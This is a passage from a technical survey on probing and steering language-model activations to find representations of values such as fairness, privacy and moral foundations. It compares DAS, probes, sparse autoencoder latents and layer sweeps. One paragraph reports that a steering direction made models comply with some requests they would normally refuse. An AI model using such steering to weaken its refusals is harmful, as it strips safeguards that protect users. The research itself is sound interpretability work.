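A high score doesn't show what the subspace represents. The 2023 paper that introduced DAS found perfect alignments for two simple relations, whether items are equal and whether one word entails another, but the entailment representation turned out to be made up of representations of the individual words. A subspace learned from the two manager sentences might likewise combine separate representations of "test score" and "surname". Some swaps also change the output by pushing activations into states that never occur naturally.

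### How the methods compare at detection

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison, testing single-direction methods on 500 concepts at two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote responses that included it, and ordinary responses to other instructions served as negatives. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. The test examples also included harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

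| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Word counts, with no access to activations | 0.914 | – |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA on positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The top three don't differ significantly at detection. The poor score for random pairs is weak evidence about the pair-difference method above, because about half of random pairs have the same label on both sides, and most of each difference comes from a change of subject.

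The most worrying result is that a classifier using only word counts scored nearly as well as the best probes. Much of the task must therefore depend on vocabulary. The concepts came from automatically written descriptions of sparse-autoencoder latents, which Wu and colleagues say often concern particular tokens and miss high-level abstractions. The paper's running example is the Golden Gate Bridge, and methods that do equally well at detecting a concept like that may not do equally well at detecting fairness.

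Scores also fell when positives were rare, as unfair acts presumably are in ordinary text. At layer 10 of the smaller model, the F1 score of the difference-in-means probe dropped from 0.92 to 0.71 when only about 1 per cent of the examples were positive. F1 combines the share of positives a probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

### Ten values, with and without a prompt

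A later result on values fits the AxBench pattern. Han and colleagues trained logistic probes to recognise answers that express one of Schwartz's ten values, and the probes reached an F1 of about 0.95. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the probe weights and measured its answers to Schwartz's questionnaire on a six-point scale. The probe directions raised the target value's score by 1.72 points on average, compared with 2.41 for the difference in means. Both used the same multiplier, so some of the gap could come from differences in vector length. To support the difference in means, Han and colleagues cite a proof that it has the largest guaranteed effect on the concept of any fixed vector one could add.

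Han and colleagues mainly asked whether a model expresses a value in the same way spontaneously and on request. They collected answers to 26,334 opening questions from real chatbot conversations under two conditions, one with an empty system prompt and one with a prompt telling the model to prioritise a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The researchers then computed a difference in means for each value, layer and condition.

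This gives two directions per value, and the cosine similarity between them was positive at every layer. To isolate what is unique to one of them, Han and colleagues subtract its projection onto the other:

unprompted only = v_u − (v_u·v_p / v_p·v_p) v_p

where v_u is the unprompted direction and v_p the prompted one. On the English questionnaire, the full unprompted direction raised scores by 1.86 points and the full prompted direction by 2.44. The part unique to the unprompted direction managed only 0.23, but the part unique to the prompted one kept 1.31. So most of the unprompted direction's effect comes from what it shares with the prompted one.

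They also apply a singular value decomposition to the two vectors, calling the first resulting direction the shared axis and using the second to tell the conditions apart. The ten shared axes were arranged roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts, with related values close together and opposed values far apart, and two dimensions captured 72.5 per cent of their variation. The axes that distinguish the conditions did not show this pattern.

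The difference between the prompted and unprompted directions was fairly similar for all ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. When Han and colleagues added this common difference to the activations, models generally followed instructions more readily, including some they would normally refuse. A rank-2 "benevolence" subspace built from these vectors would therefore have one dimension that mostly concerns benevolence and another that partly concerns obedience to the system prompt.

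There are some reasons for caution. The researchers tuned the steering strength and layer on the same questionnaire that produced these scores, though they also saw effects on two other datasets. The sorted answers aren't contrast pairs, so the answers that express achievement may just come more often from questions about work. The "shared" axis also depends on the vectors' lengths. If one vector is much longer than the other, the first singular direction will point mostly along the longer one, even if the two have nothing in common.

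### Biased answers

In *FairSteer*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) study directions they describe as fairness-related. They use BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotypes. In one question, a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old have a meeting, and the model has to say who forgot about it. Choosing the 58-year-old is the biased answer, and "not enough information" is the unbiased one.

The method uses two of the dense probes side by side. A logistic probe with a squared penalty on its weights predicts from the last token's activation whether the model is about to give a biased answer. Li and colleagues built its dataset from 58,492 BBQ questions and 10,266 general-knowledge questions, and kept a fifth for validation. In six chat models, the probe's accuracy peaked in the middle layers and was still above 87 per cent at the last layer. In Mistral-7B, it exceeded 90 per cent from layer 14.

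The second probe is a difference in means over 110 pairs, ten for each of BBQ's 11 categories. Each pair contains the same question twice, once followed by the biased answer and once by the unbiased answer. When the logistic probe detects bias, the method adds the difference vector to the activation.

Using the detector and the vector together raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy on BBQ from 48.6 to 74.0 per cent. Adding the vector to every input, without the detector, raised it only to 52.8. For Llama-3-8B, the vector alone lowered accuracy from 71.0 to 62.2, while the two together raised it to 90.2. These figures probably overstate the detector's benefit, because its training data came from the same 58,492 questions. On a separate benchmark, UNQOVER, Llama-2-13B improved from 34.0 to 53.0 per cent.

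The probe could do very well by detecting whether the model is about to abstain, rather than by detecting fairness, because its "unbiased" label means that the model chose a neutral answer such as "unknown". Even if the probe does detect bias, it detects bias in the model's own next answer. The study doesn't test whether the same direction would respond to bias in a text the model reads, such as a story about a manager who ranks applicants by surname.

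### Race in admissions and hiring decisions

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, used DAS to locate a model's representation of the race it infers from an applicant's name. They gave Gemma 2B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct invented profiles of applicants to 20 universities and for 40 jobs. Each profile had randomly drawn qualifications and a first name suggesting that the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White. The model had to answer yes or no to each application.

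The bias score is the standard deviation of the model's decisions (1 for yes, 0 for no) across four racial groups with the same qualifications, averaged over profiles and multiplied by 100. It is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two. Gemma scored 13.54 on admissions.

For DAS, the expected output was the model's own decision on the target profile with the source applicant's name. For admissions, the best subspace was at the last token of layer 10, and swapping its contents produced the expected decision 85 per cent of the time. For hiring, the best subspace was at layer 12, with a rate of 84 per cent. Llama's highest rate was about 72 per cent.

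Nguyen and Tan got the best results with large subspaces, using 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of Llama's 3,072. Specifying the Gemma subspace takes 500 × (2,048 − 500) = 774,000 numbers, and they trained it on 2,000 admissions examples, each with a yes/no outcome. They report that smaller subspaces left less interference behind but needed more training examples. The chosen rank therefore partly reflects how much data they had, and it doesn't show that Gemma needs 500 dimensions to represent race.

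Replacing the contents of the race subspace with their average over all races cut Gemma's admissions bias from 13.54 to 5.75 and raised the acceptance rate by 5 percentage points. Removing the subspace cut the bias to 2.60. Removing a random subspace of the same rank cut it to 0, but only because the model then rejected everyone, so the bias score means little without the acceptance rate. In hiring, averaging lowered Gemma's bias from 8.55 to 5.31, while removing the race subspace made the model reject everyone. For Llama, averaging reduced the bias in admissions but increased it in hiring from 26.79 to 37.84.

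The subspaces transferred poorly. When Nguyen and Tan presented the same admissions profiles to Gemma as a bulleted list, averaging within the original subspace cut the acceptance rate by 37 percentage points. The admissions subspace reduced bias in hiring from 7.28 to 2.67, but removing a random subspace also reduced it, to 3.95. Each swap changes the whole name, so the subspace may also encode other things a name conveys, such as gender or class.

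A model can represent an applicant's race without representing whether a decision was fair, and judgments of fairness often don't involve race. To look for the concept of fairness with DAS, a researcher would swap activations between stories, for example from one where a manager ranks applicants by test score into one where the manager ranks them by surname, and check whether the model's verdict on the manager changes.

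## Sparse probes on neurons and autoencoder latents

A dense probe for fairness can score well by adding up thousands of small contributions, so a high score doesn't show how many units of the model carry the information. With a sparse probe, a researcher limits the number of units in advance and measures how well the probe still predicts fairness. If five neurons out of 14,336 predict it almost as well as the whole layer, the researcher can examine each one individually.

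### Choosing k units

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights:

minimise loss(w, b), with no more than k non-zero entries in w

The loss is usually the logistic loss from the previous section. Choosing the units is much harder than fitting the weights, because one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons, which makes about 5 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced k-sparse probing for large language models, therefore compared several ways of narrowing the search.

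The quickest method is to score each neuron separately, keep the k highest-scoring ones, and fit a new logistic probe on those alone. The score may be the absolute difference between a neuron's average activations on fair and unfair texts, or mutual information, which measures how much the neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Ranking neurons separately can miss those that help only in combination. In the four-text example from the previous section, the third coordinate had the same average in both classes, so it would rank last by difference in averages, yet least squares gave it as much weight as the first. Ranking can also select k near-duplicates, such as five neurons that all respond to the word "unfair".

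An L1 penalty selects neurons as the probe is fitted. It adds λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) to the loss, whereas ridge regression adds the squares of the weights, also multiplied by λ. Suppose three standardised, uncorrelated neurons have correlations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 with the label. With a suitably scaled squared-error loss and λ = 0.1, ridge regression gives weights of 0.45, 0.18 and 0.045. The L1 penalty subtracts 0.1 from each correlation and stops at zero, giving weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The researcher raises λ until few enough weights are nonzero, or keeps only the k largest. When several neurons carry the same information, the penalty may keep one of them more or less arbitrarily, so a new sample of texts can produce a different set of neurons.

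Adaptive thresholding narrows the list in stages. A researcher might fit a probe on 500 neurons, keep the 200 with the largest weights, refit, keep 50, and continue down to k. Refitting allows a neuron to gain weight after nearly identical neurons are removed. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues also used an exact solver, which can prove that no other set of k neurons fits the training data better. To save computing time, they first discarded neurons with small mean differences, so the proof covers only the remaining neurons.

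They applied these methods to more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, parts of speech and the occupations of well-known people, but no moral values. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed to respond to broad properties of the context, such as whether the text was Python code. In the early layers, the models represented compounds like "social security" with combinations of neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and use the term superposition for the underlying arrangement, in which a model represents more features than it has units.

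Larger models represented features more sparsely on average. As model size increased, some features gained a dedicated neuron, some split into finer features, and many didn't change.

The errors of a sparse probe can help identify what its neurons detect. Gurnee and colleagues look separately at the two parts of the F1 score, precision (the fraction of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the fraction of positives it finds). A neuron that activates on unfair hiring but not on unfair grading would have high precision and low recall as an unfairness detector, because it represents something narrower. A neuron that activates on every kind of wrongdoing would have high recall and low precision, and so would a polysemantic neuron that responds to unfairness and to unrelated things.

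### Why the basis matters

Sparsity depends on the choice of axes, and the four-text example shows what that means for a probe. In its first two coordinates, the difference in means was (2, 0.5), and the first coordinate alone separated the four texts. If the model had stored the same information along axes rotated by 45 degrees, that direction would be about (1.77, −1.06), with large entries in both coordinates. One rotated coordinate would still happen to separate those four texts, but it fails once the dataset contains a fifth, unfair text at (1, 3):

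| Text | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | (2, 1) | (2.12, −0.71) |
| Fair | (3, 1) | (2.83, −1.41) |
| Unfair | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Unfair | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Unfair | (1, 3) | (2.83, 1.41) |

Before the rotation, the first coordinate is at least 2 for every fair text and at most 1 for every unfair one. After the rotation, one fair text and one unfair text share a first coordinate of 2.83, and another such pair shares a second coordinate of −0.71, so no threshold on either coordinate alone separates fair from unfair texts. A probe that uses both coordinates still separates them, because subtracting the second from the first gives 1.41 times the original first coordinate.

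A 1-sparse probe on the residual stream could fail in this way even if the model represented fairness perfectly along one direction, because the stream's axes are arbitrary. Researchers therefore usually apply sparse probes to MLP neurons, the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or, sometimes, attention heads.

### Sparse autoencoder latents

An SAE provides a new basis with many more units than the activation has coordinates. Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyScalpel*, use a common version:

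z = Top_m(W_enc (h − b))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

Here h is the activation, z holds the latents, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Top_m keeps the m largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Other SAEs let a latent become active whenever it exceeds a learned threshold. Training adjusts the matrices to minimise |h − ĥ|² over a large collection of text. Frikha and colleagues used about a billion tokens to train a dictionary of 65,536 latents for Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 coordinates. They also added a second loss term that trains long-inactive latents to reconstruct what the others miss. The training uses no value labels, so a researcher still has to find the latents that are associated with fairness.

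In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) do this with the ranking method. They subtract each latent's average activation on negative examples from its average on positive ones, keep the k latents with the largest absolute differences, and fit an L1-penalized logistic probe on those. The output is w₁z₁ + … + w_k z_k + b, where b is the probe's own offset.

Each latent also has a direction in the residual stream, given by its column of W_dec. If D is a matrix with the k chosen columns, and none of them is a combination of the others, they span a rank-k subspace, and the projection onto it is

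P = D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ

The middle term corrects for overlap between decoder directions, which are rarely perpendicular. For example, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0) span the plane of the first two coordinates. The activation (1, 0, 0) already lies in that plane, so the formula correctly leaves it unchanged. Projecting onto each direction separately and adding the results would instead give (1.64, 0.48, 0).

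A latent's activation depends on its row of W_enc and on whether it is among the m largest, so the probe isn't a linear function of h. The decoder directions describe what each latent contributes to the reconstruction. A researcher who finds a good probe on three latents and then removes the span of their decoder directions is therefore testing something related to, but different from, what the probe uses.

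### What a dictionary can miss

The reconstruction is imperfect, and a probe on the latents cannot use the error h − ĥ. If part of the privacy information is in that error, the sparse probe will miss it, but a dense probe on h may detect it. The error can also distort interventions. Frikha and colleagues measured how often a model revealed memorised e-mail addresses when they replaced its activations with the reconstruction and changed nothing else. The rate stayed about the same at layer 9 but fell considerably at layer 20. They suggest that information about the addresses becomes less prominent in deeper layers. Another possible explanation is that the SAE at layer 20 failed to reconstruct the relevant information, in which case ablating latents there would appear to work even if the researcher had chosen the wrong ones.

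To remove a set of latents without this problem, a researcher can keep the error and subtract only what those latents contribute: h′ = h − (z₁d₁ + … + z_k d_k), where d₁ to d_k are their decoder directions.

A dictionary may also divide a concept differently from the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent in Gemma-2-9B that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, its AUROC dropped to 0.64, and the latent didn't activate on the French phrase. An apparent privacy latent might cover medical records but not gossip, or the word "confidential" but not a secret told in other words. A probe that uses enough latents can combine them to cover the concept, but only the parts that occur in its training examples.

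The training run that produced the dictionary also adds uncertainty. Training starts from random weights and optimizes for accurate reconstruction with few active latents, which more than one dictionary can achieve. Two runs on the same activations may therefore divide fairness into different pieces, or one may have a single latent where the other has four. A one-latent probe found in one dictionary partly reflects that dictionary, and repeating the selection with a second seed and a second dictionary size would help to separate the dictionary's effects from the model's properties. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference to probe performance, although dictionaries with more active latents per token did better.

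### Latents against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE latents make better probes than raw activations, using 113 yes/no tasks. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, basketball players and grammatical sentences, so the average result is weak evidence about probes for any particular value-related feature. The main experiments used the last-token activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and the team repeated the central ones on Llama-3.1-8B. They built SAE probes from 16 or 128 latents and compared them with five kinds of probe on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

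With so many methods, one will often score best on a given test by luck. The researchers therefore chose the best method for each task on validation data and recorded only that method's score on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. If the SAE probes helped, adding them would raise the average test score.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected the latents to help more in difficult conditions, so they tried four of these:

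| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | From 5 to 95 per cent positive | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
| Changed texts | Eight tasks with altered test texts, such as translations | SAE probes often worse |

The last row is the most discouraging for value research because value probes already lose accuracy on unseen wordings and scenarios. Removing latents that looked irrelevant to the task recovered only a little of the loss. In the living-room example, the main latent was relevant, but only in English.

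Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on a single dataset. Their probes used each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, but the ordinary probes still used only one token. The researchers then gave the ordinary probes a learned weighted average over tokens and selected between the one-token and many-token versions of each type of probe. The SAE share fell to 8.7 per cent.

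Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported better results on safety-related datasets by using the whole dictionary and recording only whether each latent was active. But they too compared against one-token probes, and a probe on the whole dictionary is no longer sparse in the sense used here. Newer SAE designs may help a little. Across eight designs from October 2023 to December 2024, probe scores rose slightly with publication date, but the differences within each period were much larger than the trend.

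Individual latents did prove useful for diagnosing datasets. In a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, one latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 but responded mostly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop. A fairness dataset could contain the same flaw, and a sparse probe makes it easy to spot because there are so few units to inspect. (Logistic regression revealed it too, after the researchers applied the probe to 2.8 million tokens of other text and looked at where it scored highest.)

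These results concern accuracy, but a researcher may instead want to know how concentrated a feature is. A single latent that detected fairness with an AUROC of 0.95 would be an important finding even if a dense probe reached 0.97.

### Neurons that respond to opposing values

Researchers can also find value-related neurons without fitting a probe. In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for neurons that respond differently to opposite values. Their method, ValueLocate, covers the four broad groups in Schwartz's theory (openness to change, self-transcendence, conservation and self-enhancement), none of which is named fairness or privacy.

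Each prompt contains a description of a person who holds a value, or of a person who holds the opposite, followed by a question about an everyday dilemma. The researchers add up a neuron's activation over all the tokens of the prompt and record whether the total is positive. For each neuron they then compute

δ = share of value prompts with a positive total − share of opposite prompts with a positive total

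Neurons with δ above 3 percentage points count as supporting the value, and those below −3 count as opposing it. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4 per cent of each layer's 14,336 neurons qualified, or at most 57 per layer. Most of these neurons were near layer 15.

Su and colleagues test these neurons by multiplying the activations of the supporting ones by 1 + δγ, with γ usually set to 2, and setting positive activations of the opposing ones to zero. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how strongly the answers express the value. They compare ValueLocate with three neuron-finding methods that other researchers had designed for other purposes. ValueLocate's neurons had the highest score in 14 of 16 combinations of model and value group, and tied for the highest in another. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score for openness to change was 4.68, against 4.42 for the best alternative. Editing 10 to 50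 of the value neurons raised scores steadily, whereas editing the same number of random neurons made little difference.

So small groups of neurons can influence which values a model expresses. The figure of 0.4 per cent is much weaker evidence that the values are concentrated in those neurons, because it depends on the cut-off. Su and colleagues chose a cut-off of 3 points based on how well the editing worked, since text quality had stabilised by then and value scores were still fairly high. A neuron can pass this cut-off and still be nearly useless as a detector. If its total is positive on 52 per cent of value prompts and 49 per cent of opposite ones, using it to guess the value would give the right answer only 51.5 per cent of the time. A classifier might predict the value well by combining many weak neurons, including some below the cut-off, but ValueLocate doesn't fit one. The selection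 also uses activations on the value descriptions, so some neurons may respond to how the descriptions are worded. Su and colleagues reduced that risk by asking GPT-4o to leave out the value's name and keywords.

### Moral foundations as vectors and as latents

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing sparse and dense methods on fairness. They study the five foundations of a theory in moral psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The dense part of the study covers seven base models and their seven instruction-tuned versions, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

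For each moral foundation, the researchers collected just over 200 one-sentence scenarios, most of them written by GPT-5-mini and all reviewed by people. They averaged the last-token activations on these scenarios and subtracted the average on a similar number of breaches of social convention. They projected Reddit posts that people had labeled for moral content onto the resulting vectors. In all seven base models, posts about each foundation scored higher than non-moral posts at the best layer, so the directions exist before instruction tuning. Tuning strengthened some of them, such as care in Llama-3.1-8B, and weakened all five in Qwen2.5-7B.

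The separation was modest. Qwen2.5-7B had the clearest results of any base model, with an average AUROC of 0.66, but this figure is somewhat optimistic because the best layer was chosen on the same posts. Separation was particularly poor for fairness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where fairness posts scored lower than non-moral posts in some layers.

The sparse analysis covers the four models that had suitable SAEs. For each foundation and layer, Yu and colleagues chose the ten latents whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity with the dense vector. Because the latents were chosen for resembling the vector, they can't independently confirm what it represents. If the fairness vector partly represents formal language, the latents chosen to match it will too.

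To see what the latents respond to, the researchers searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that most activated each one. GPT-5.1 wrote descriptions of the latents, and five people checked the descriptions of those it had linked to a foundation, correcting about 8 per cent. The descriptions suggest that a foundation splits into many parts. In the two Llama models, latents linked to care include ones for atrocities, childhood development and safety policy. Yu and colleagues also report a division between physical suffering and emotional distress in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but in their list of latents, the example they give for emotional distress has the description "Organizational management systems, methods, and processes".

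The latents linked to fairness are less convincing than most of those for care. One in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to the strength and quality of scientific evidence, and its sample passage is about screening adults for obesity. Another responds to laws, policies and institutional decisions. One in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responds to corporate responsibility and business ethics, which is closer to fairness. None of these examples plainly means "this person was treated unfairly". Some of the mismatch may come from the descriptions, since automatic labels can be badly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

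### Steering with latents

Yu and colleagues compared the latents with the dense vectors by steering. For each foundation, they normalized the ten decoder directions to unit length, summed them, and normalized the sum. They added multiples of this vector to the residual stream and measured how the model's answers to a moral questionnaire changed. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation, the latent-based vector changed the answers more than the dense one. The advantage was clear for loyalty and authority in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the dense vectors had little effect.

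The sum is a single direction, so this compares two rank-1 interventions, which may be quite similar. Suppose each of the ten decoder directions has a cosine of only 0.2 with the dense vector and they are otherwise orthogonal to each other. Their sum would have a cosine of 0.54 with the dense vector, because the shared component grows faster than the rest as the directions are added. Summing the latents may also filter out noise in the dense vector, which would explain the better steering even if none of the ten represents the foundation by itself.

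Latent steering had the larger effect, but at the strongest setting it also lowered one model's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost about 3.4 percentage points, compared with at most 0.6 for the dense vector. Some of the change in its moral answers may therefore come from a broader disruption. Steering with the sum of ten random latents would show how much of the effect any ten decoder directions could produce.

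Frikha and colleagues compared sparse and dense interventions on privacy in the sense of memorised data. They trained Gemma-2-2B further on the Enron e-mails and gave it 13,200 prompts asking for particular people's addresses. It answered correctly 5.15 per cent of the time. The researchers then intervened at layer 9, either on SAE latents or directly on the coordinates of the residual stream. Accuracy below is the average on three question-answering benchmarks:

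| Intervention | Latents: accuracy (%) | Latents: leaks (%) | Coordinates: accuracy (%) | Coordinates: leaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.52 | 5.15 | 58.77 | 5.15 |
| Remove top 100 | 58.54 | 3.72 | 58.10 | 4.58 |
| Remove top 1,000 | 58.25 | 0.03 | 58.07 | 2.83 |
| Remove top 2,000 | 58.05 | 0.01 | 55.40 | 0.01 |
| Steer with probe on selected units, strength 300 | 58.19 | 0.00 | 58.07 | 0.03 |
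| Steer with difference in means, strength 200 | 56.60 | 0.00 | 57.25 | 0.00 |
| Steer with difference in means, strength 300 | 53.83 | 0.00 | 56.71 | 0.00 |

Frikha and colleagues conclude that latents give a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than neurons. The removal results favour latents, but the "neurons" in this comparison are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no preferred basis. Removing 2,000 of them also leaves only 304 coordinates, so the loss of accuracy isn't surprising. MLP neurons would have been a fairer comparison. The difference in means, which doesn't need a sparse basis, worked better without the SAE at both strengths in the table.

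The selection method is also rather crude. The researchers ranked latents by how strongly they activated on passages containing e-mail addresses, without subtracting their activation on other text, so a latent that activates strongly on all text would also rank high.

Sparsity seems to have helped when data were scarce. With 1 per cent of the data, leaks rose from zero to 2.52 per cent when steering used a probe on all the latents at strength 250, but steering with a probe on selected latents still prevented them entirely. Kantamneni and colleagues found that latents gave no average advantage with few examples, but they measured prediction on many tasks, while Frikha and colleagues measured interventions on one, so the findings don't conflict.

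### Sufficient units and concentrated information

If five neurons predict fairness well, they are sufficient for predicting it on that dataset, but this can happen by chance. With five fair and five unfair texts, an unrelated neuron has a 2 in 252 chance of ranking all of one class above all of the other, so about 114 of 14,336 independent neurons would do so. More texts quickly reduce the number of such accidents, but they don't remove shortcuts. If every unfair text mentions a surname and no fair text does, one surname neuron will be sufficient however many texts there are.

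To show that information about fairness is concentrated in the five chosen neurons, a researcher also needs to test the others, for example by fitting a new probe on the remaining 14,331. Suppose the original five reach an AUROC of 0.95 and a dense probe on the whole layer reaches 0.97. If the new probe reaches only 0.60, most of the information that a linear probe can use was in those five. If it still reaches 0.96, the model represents fairness redundantly, and the five were one of many selections that would have worked.

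If probe performance rises steeply with k and levels off at k = 3, this suggests a compact representation in the chosen basis, while a slow climb over hundreds of units suggests a distributed one. The e-mail experiment tested an intervention rather than a probe. Removing 100 latents left most of the leaks in place, and preventing nearly all of them required removing about 1,000. Those latents make up only 1.5 per cent of the dictionary, but their decoder directions could span a subspace with 1,000 of the residual stream's 2,304 dimensions.

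The selection should also survive a change of examples. A researcher could choose neurons using stories about hiring and test them on stories about grading or sharing food, then repeat the selection in the opposite direction. If both selections return largely the same neurons, those neurons are better candidates for representing unfairness in general. If the hiring neurons fail on the grading stories while a dense probe trained on the same hiring stories succeeds, the layer contains a more general signal that the sparse selection missed. (Whether the same neurons also respond to privacy violations is a further matter, and it requires examples of both values.)

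## Comparing layers and sites

Even a good fairness probe describes only the layer and site where the researcher took the activations. To compare locations, researchers run a sweep, in which they train the same kind of probe at every layer and site, using the same training and test texts for each, and record the held-out scores. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a sweep of three sites per layer (attention output, MLP output and the residual stream after the layer) gives 96 scores. Probing each layer's 32 attention heads separately would add another 1,024.

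Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, probed those three sites in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The probe had to recognise the relation between two words, such as opposites (happy, sad) or a thing and its category (dog, animal), so the task had no moral content. They kept training words out of the test set, and a value study should do the same with its training scenarios.

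For a fairness probe, a few rows of the table might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Layer | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 14 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

In this example, the MLP at layer 8 does the useful computation and layer 20 contributes almost nothing, even though the highest score is in the residual stream at layer 20.

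### What the stream carries forward

The residual stream is a running sum, so the activation after layer 20 still includes what the MLP added at layer 8. A linear probe's score is therefore also a sum, with one contribution from each earlier component. Suppose the MLP at layer 8 adds 3 to the score for fair texts and subtracts 3 for unfair ones, and no other component adds anything along the probe's direction. The score would then be 3 or −3 after layer 8 and every later layer, so the probe would do equally well at all of them.

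In real residual streams, later layers may write unrelated material along the same direction, which lowers probe accuracy, or may remove the information. A rise in accuracy between layers is more informative than high accuracy at one layer, although a rise can also mean that a layer has made existing information easier for a linear probe to detect.

Attention and MLP outputs show what a layer adds at one token position, which is closer to what a researcher wants to know but still doesn't identify where the model first computed the concept. An MLP may read the verdict "unfair" from the residual stream and simply add to it. An attention head may take a verdict that the model formed several layers earlier, at the word "surname", and copy it to the last token. Sweeping over token positions as well as layers would help separate copying from computing.

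In Diera and Scherp's sweep, the word relations were easier to read from the residual stream and the MLP outputs than from the attention outputs. The result for the residual stream is unsurprising, because the stream contains everything that the attention and MLP components have added so far.

### Sites of different size

Comparing scores across sites isn't quite fair either, because the sites differ in width. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single head gives 128 numbers per token, the residual stream 4,096 and the MLP neurons 14,336. With 400 training texts, an unregularized probe can usually fit any labels perfectly at the two wider sites, but not on one head. A wider site may therefore score worse on held-out texts even if it holds more information.

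The scale of the activations also affects the comparison. If activations at one layer are ten times as large as at another, weights a tenth of the size produce the same scores. The ridge penalty on those weights is only a hundredth as large, so the same λ regularises the probe much less. Diera and Scherp correct for scale by standardising every coordinate, using means and standard deviations from the training texts alone. Choosing λ separately for each cell, on validation texts, corrects for most of the scale effect that remains.

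### Peak depth and mean layer

Researchers often summarise a sweep with one or two numbers. Peak depth is the layer with the highest held-out score. Diera and Scherp also use the accuracy-weighted mean layer, which they call the centre of mass:

mean layer = sum of (l × a_l) / sum of a_l

where a_l is the accuracy at layer l. They divide both measures by the index of the last layer, so that 0 is the first layer and 1 the last.

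Three invented curves for a seven-layer model show how little these numbers can mean. Chance is 0.50.

| Curve | Accuracy at layers 0 to 6 | Peak depth | Mean layer | Mean layer after subtracting chance | Peak minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.82, 0.81, 0.83, 0.81 | 5 | 3.01 | 3.03 | 0.02 |
| Sharp | 0.50, 0.52, 0.70, 0.95, 0.70, 0.52, 0.50 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.32 |
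| Late | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.55, 0.75, 0.90, 0.88 | 5 | 3.48 | 5.03 | 0.25 |

The flat curve has the same peak depth as the late curve and almost the same mean layer as the sharp curve. In a test of 400 texts, the probe gets four more answers right at layer 5, where the flat curve peaks, than at layers 2 and 3, so another sample could easily move the peak. Subtracting chance from each accuracy helps with the late curve, because layers where the probe is only guessing pull its raw mean layer towards the middle, but it can't help with the flat curve, which has no location to find.

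Diera and Scherp's real curves were closer to the flat row than to the sharp one. Peak accuracy exceeded the average over layers by only 0.02 to 0.09, and the peak's position varied widely when they resampled the test examples. The mean layer was near 0.5 for every relation and model, which they take as a sign that most of the signal is in the middle layers. But a perfectly flat curve also has a mean layer of 0.5, so this result is equally consistent with every layer being equally informative. The whole curve, with an interval around each point, is much harder to misread.

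### Value heads

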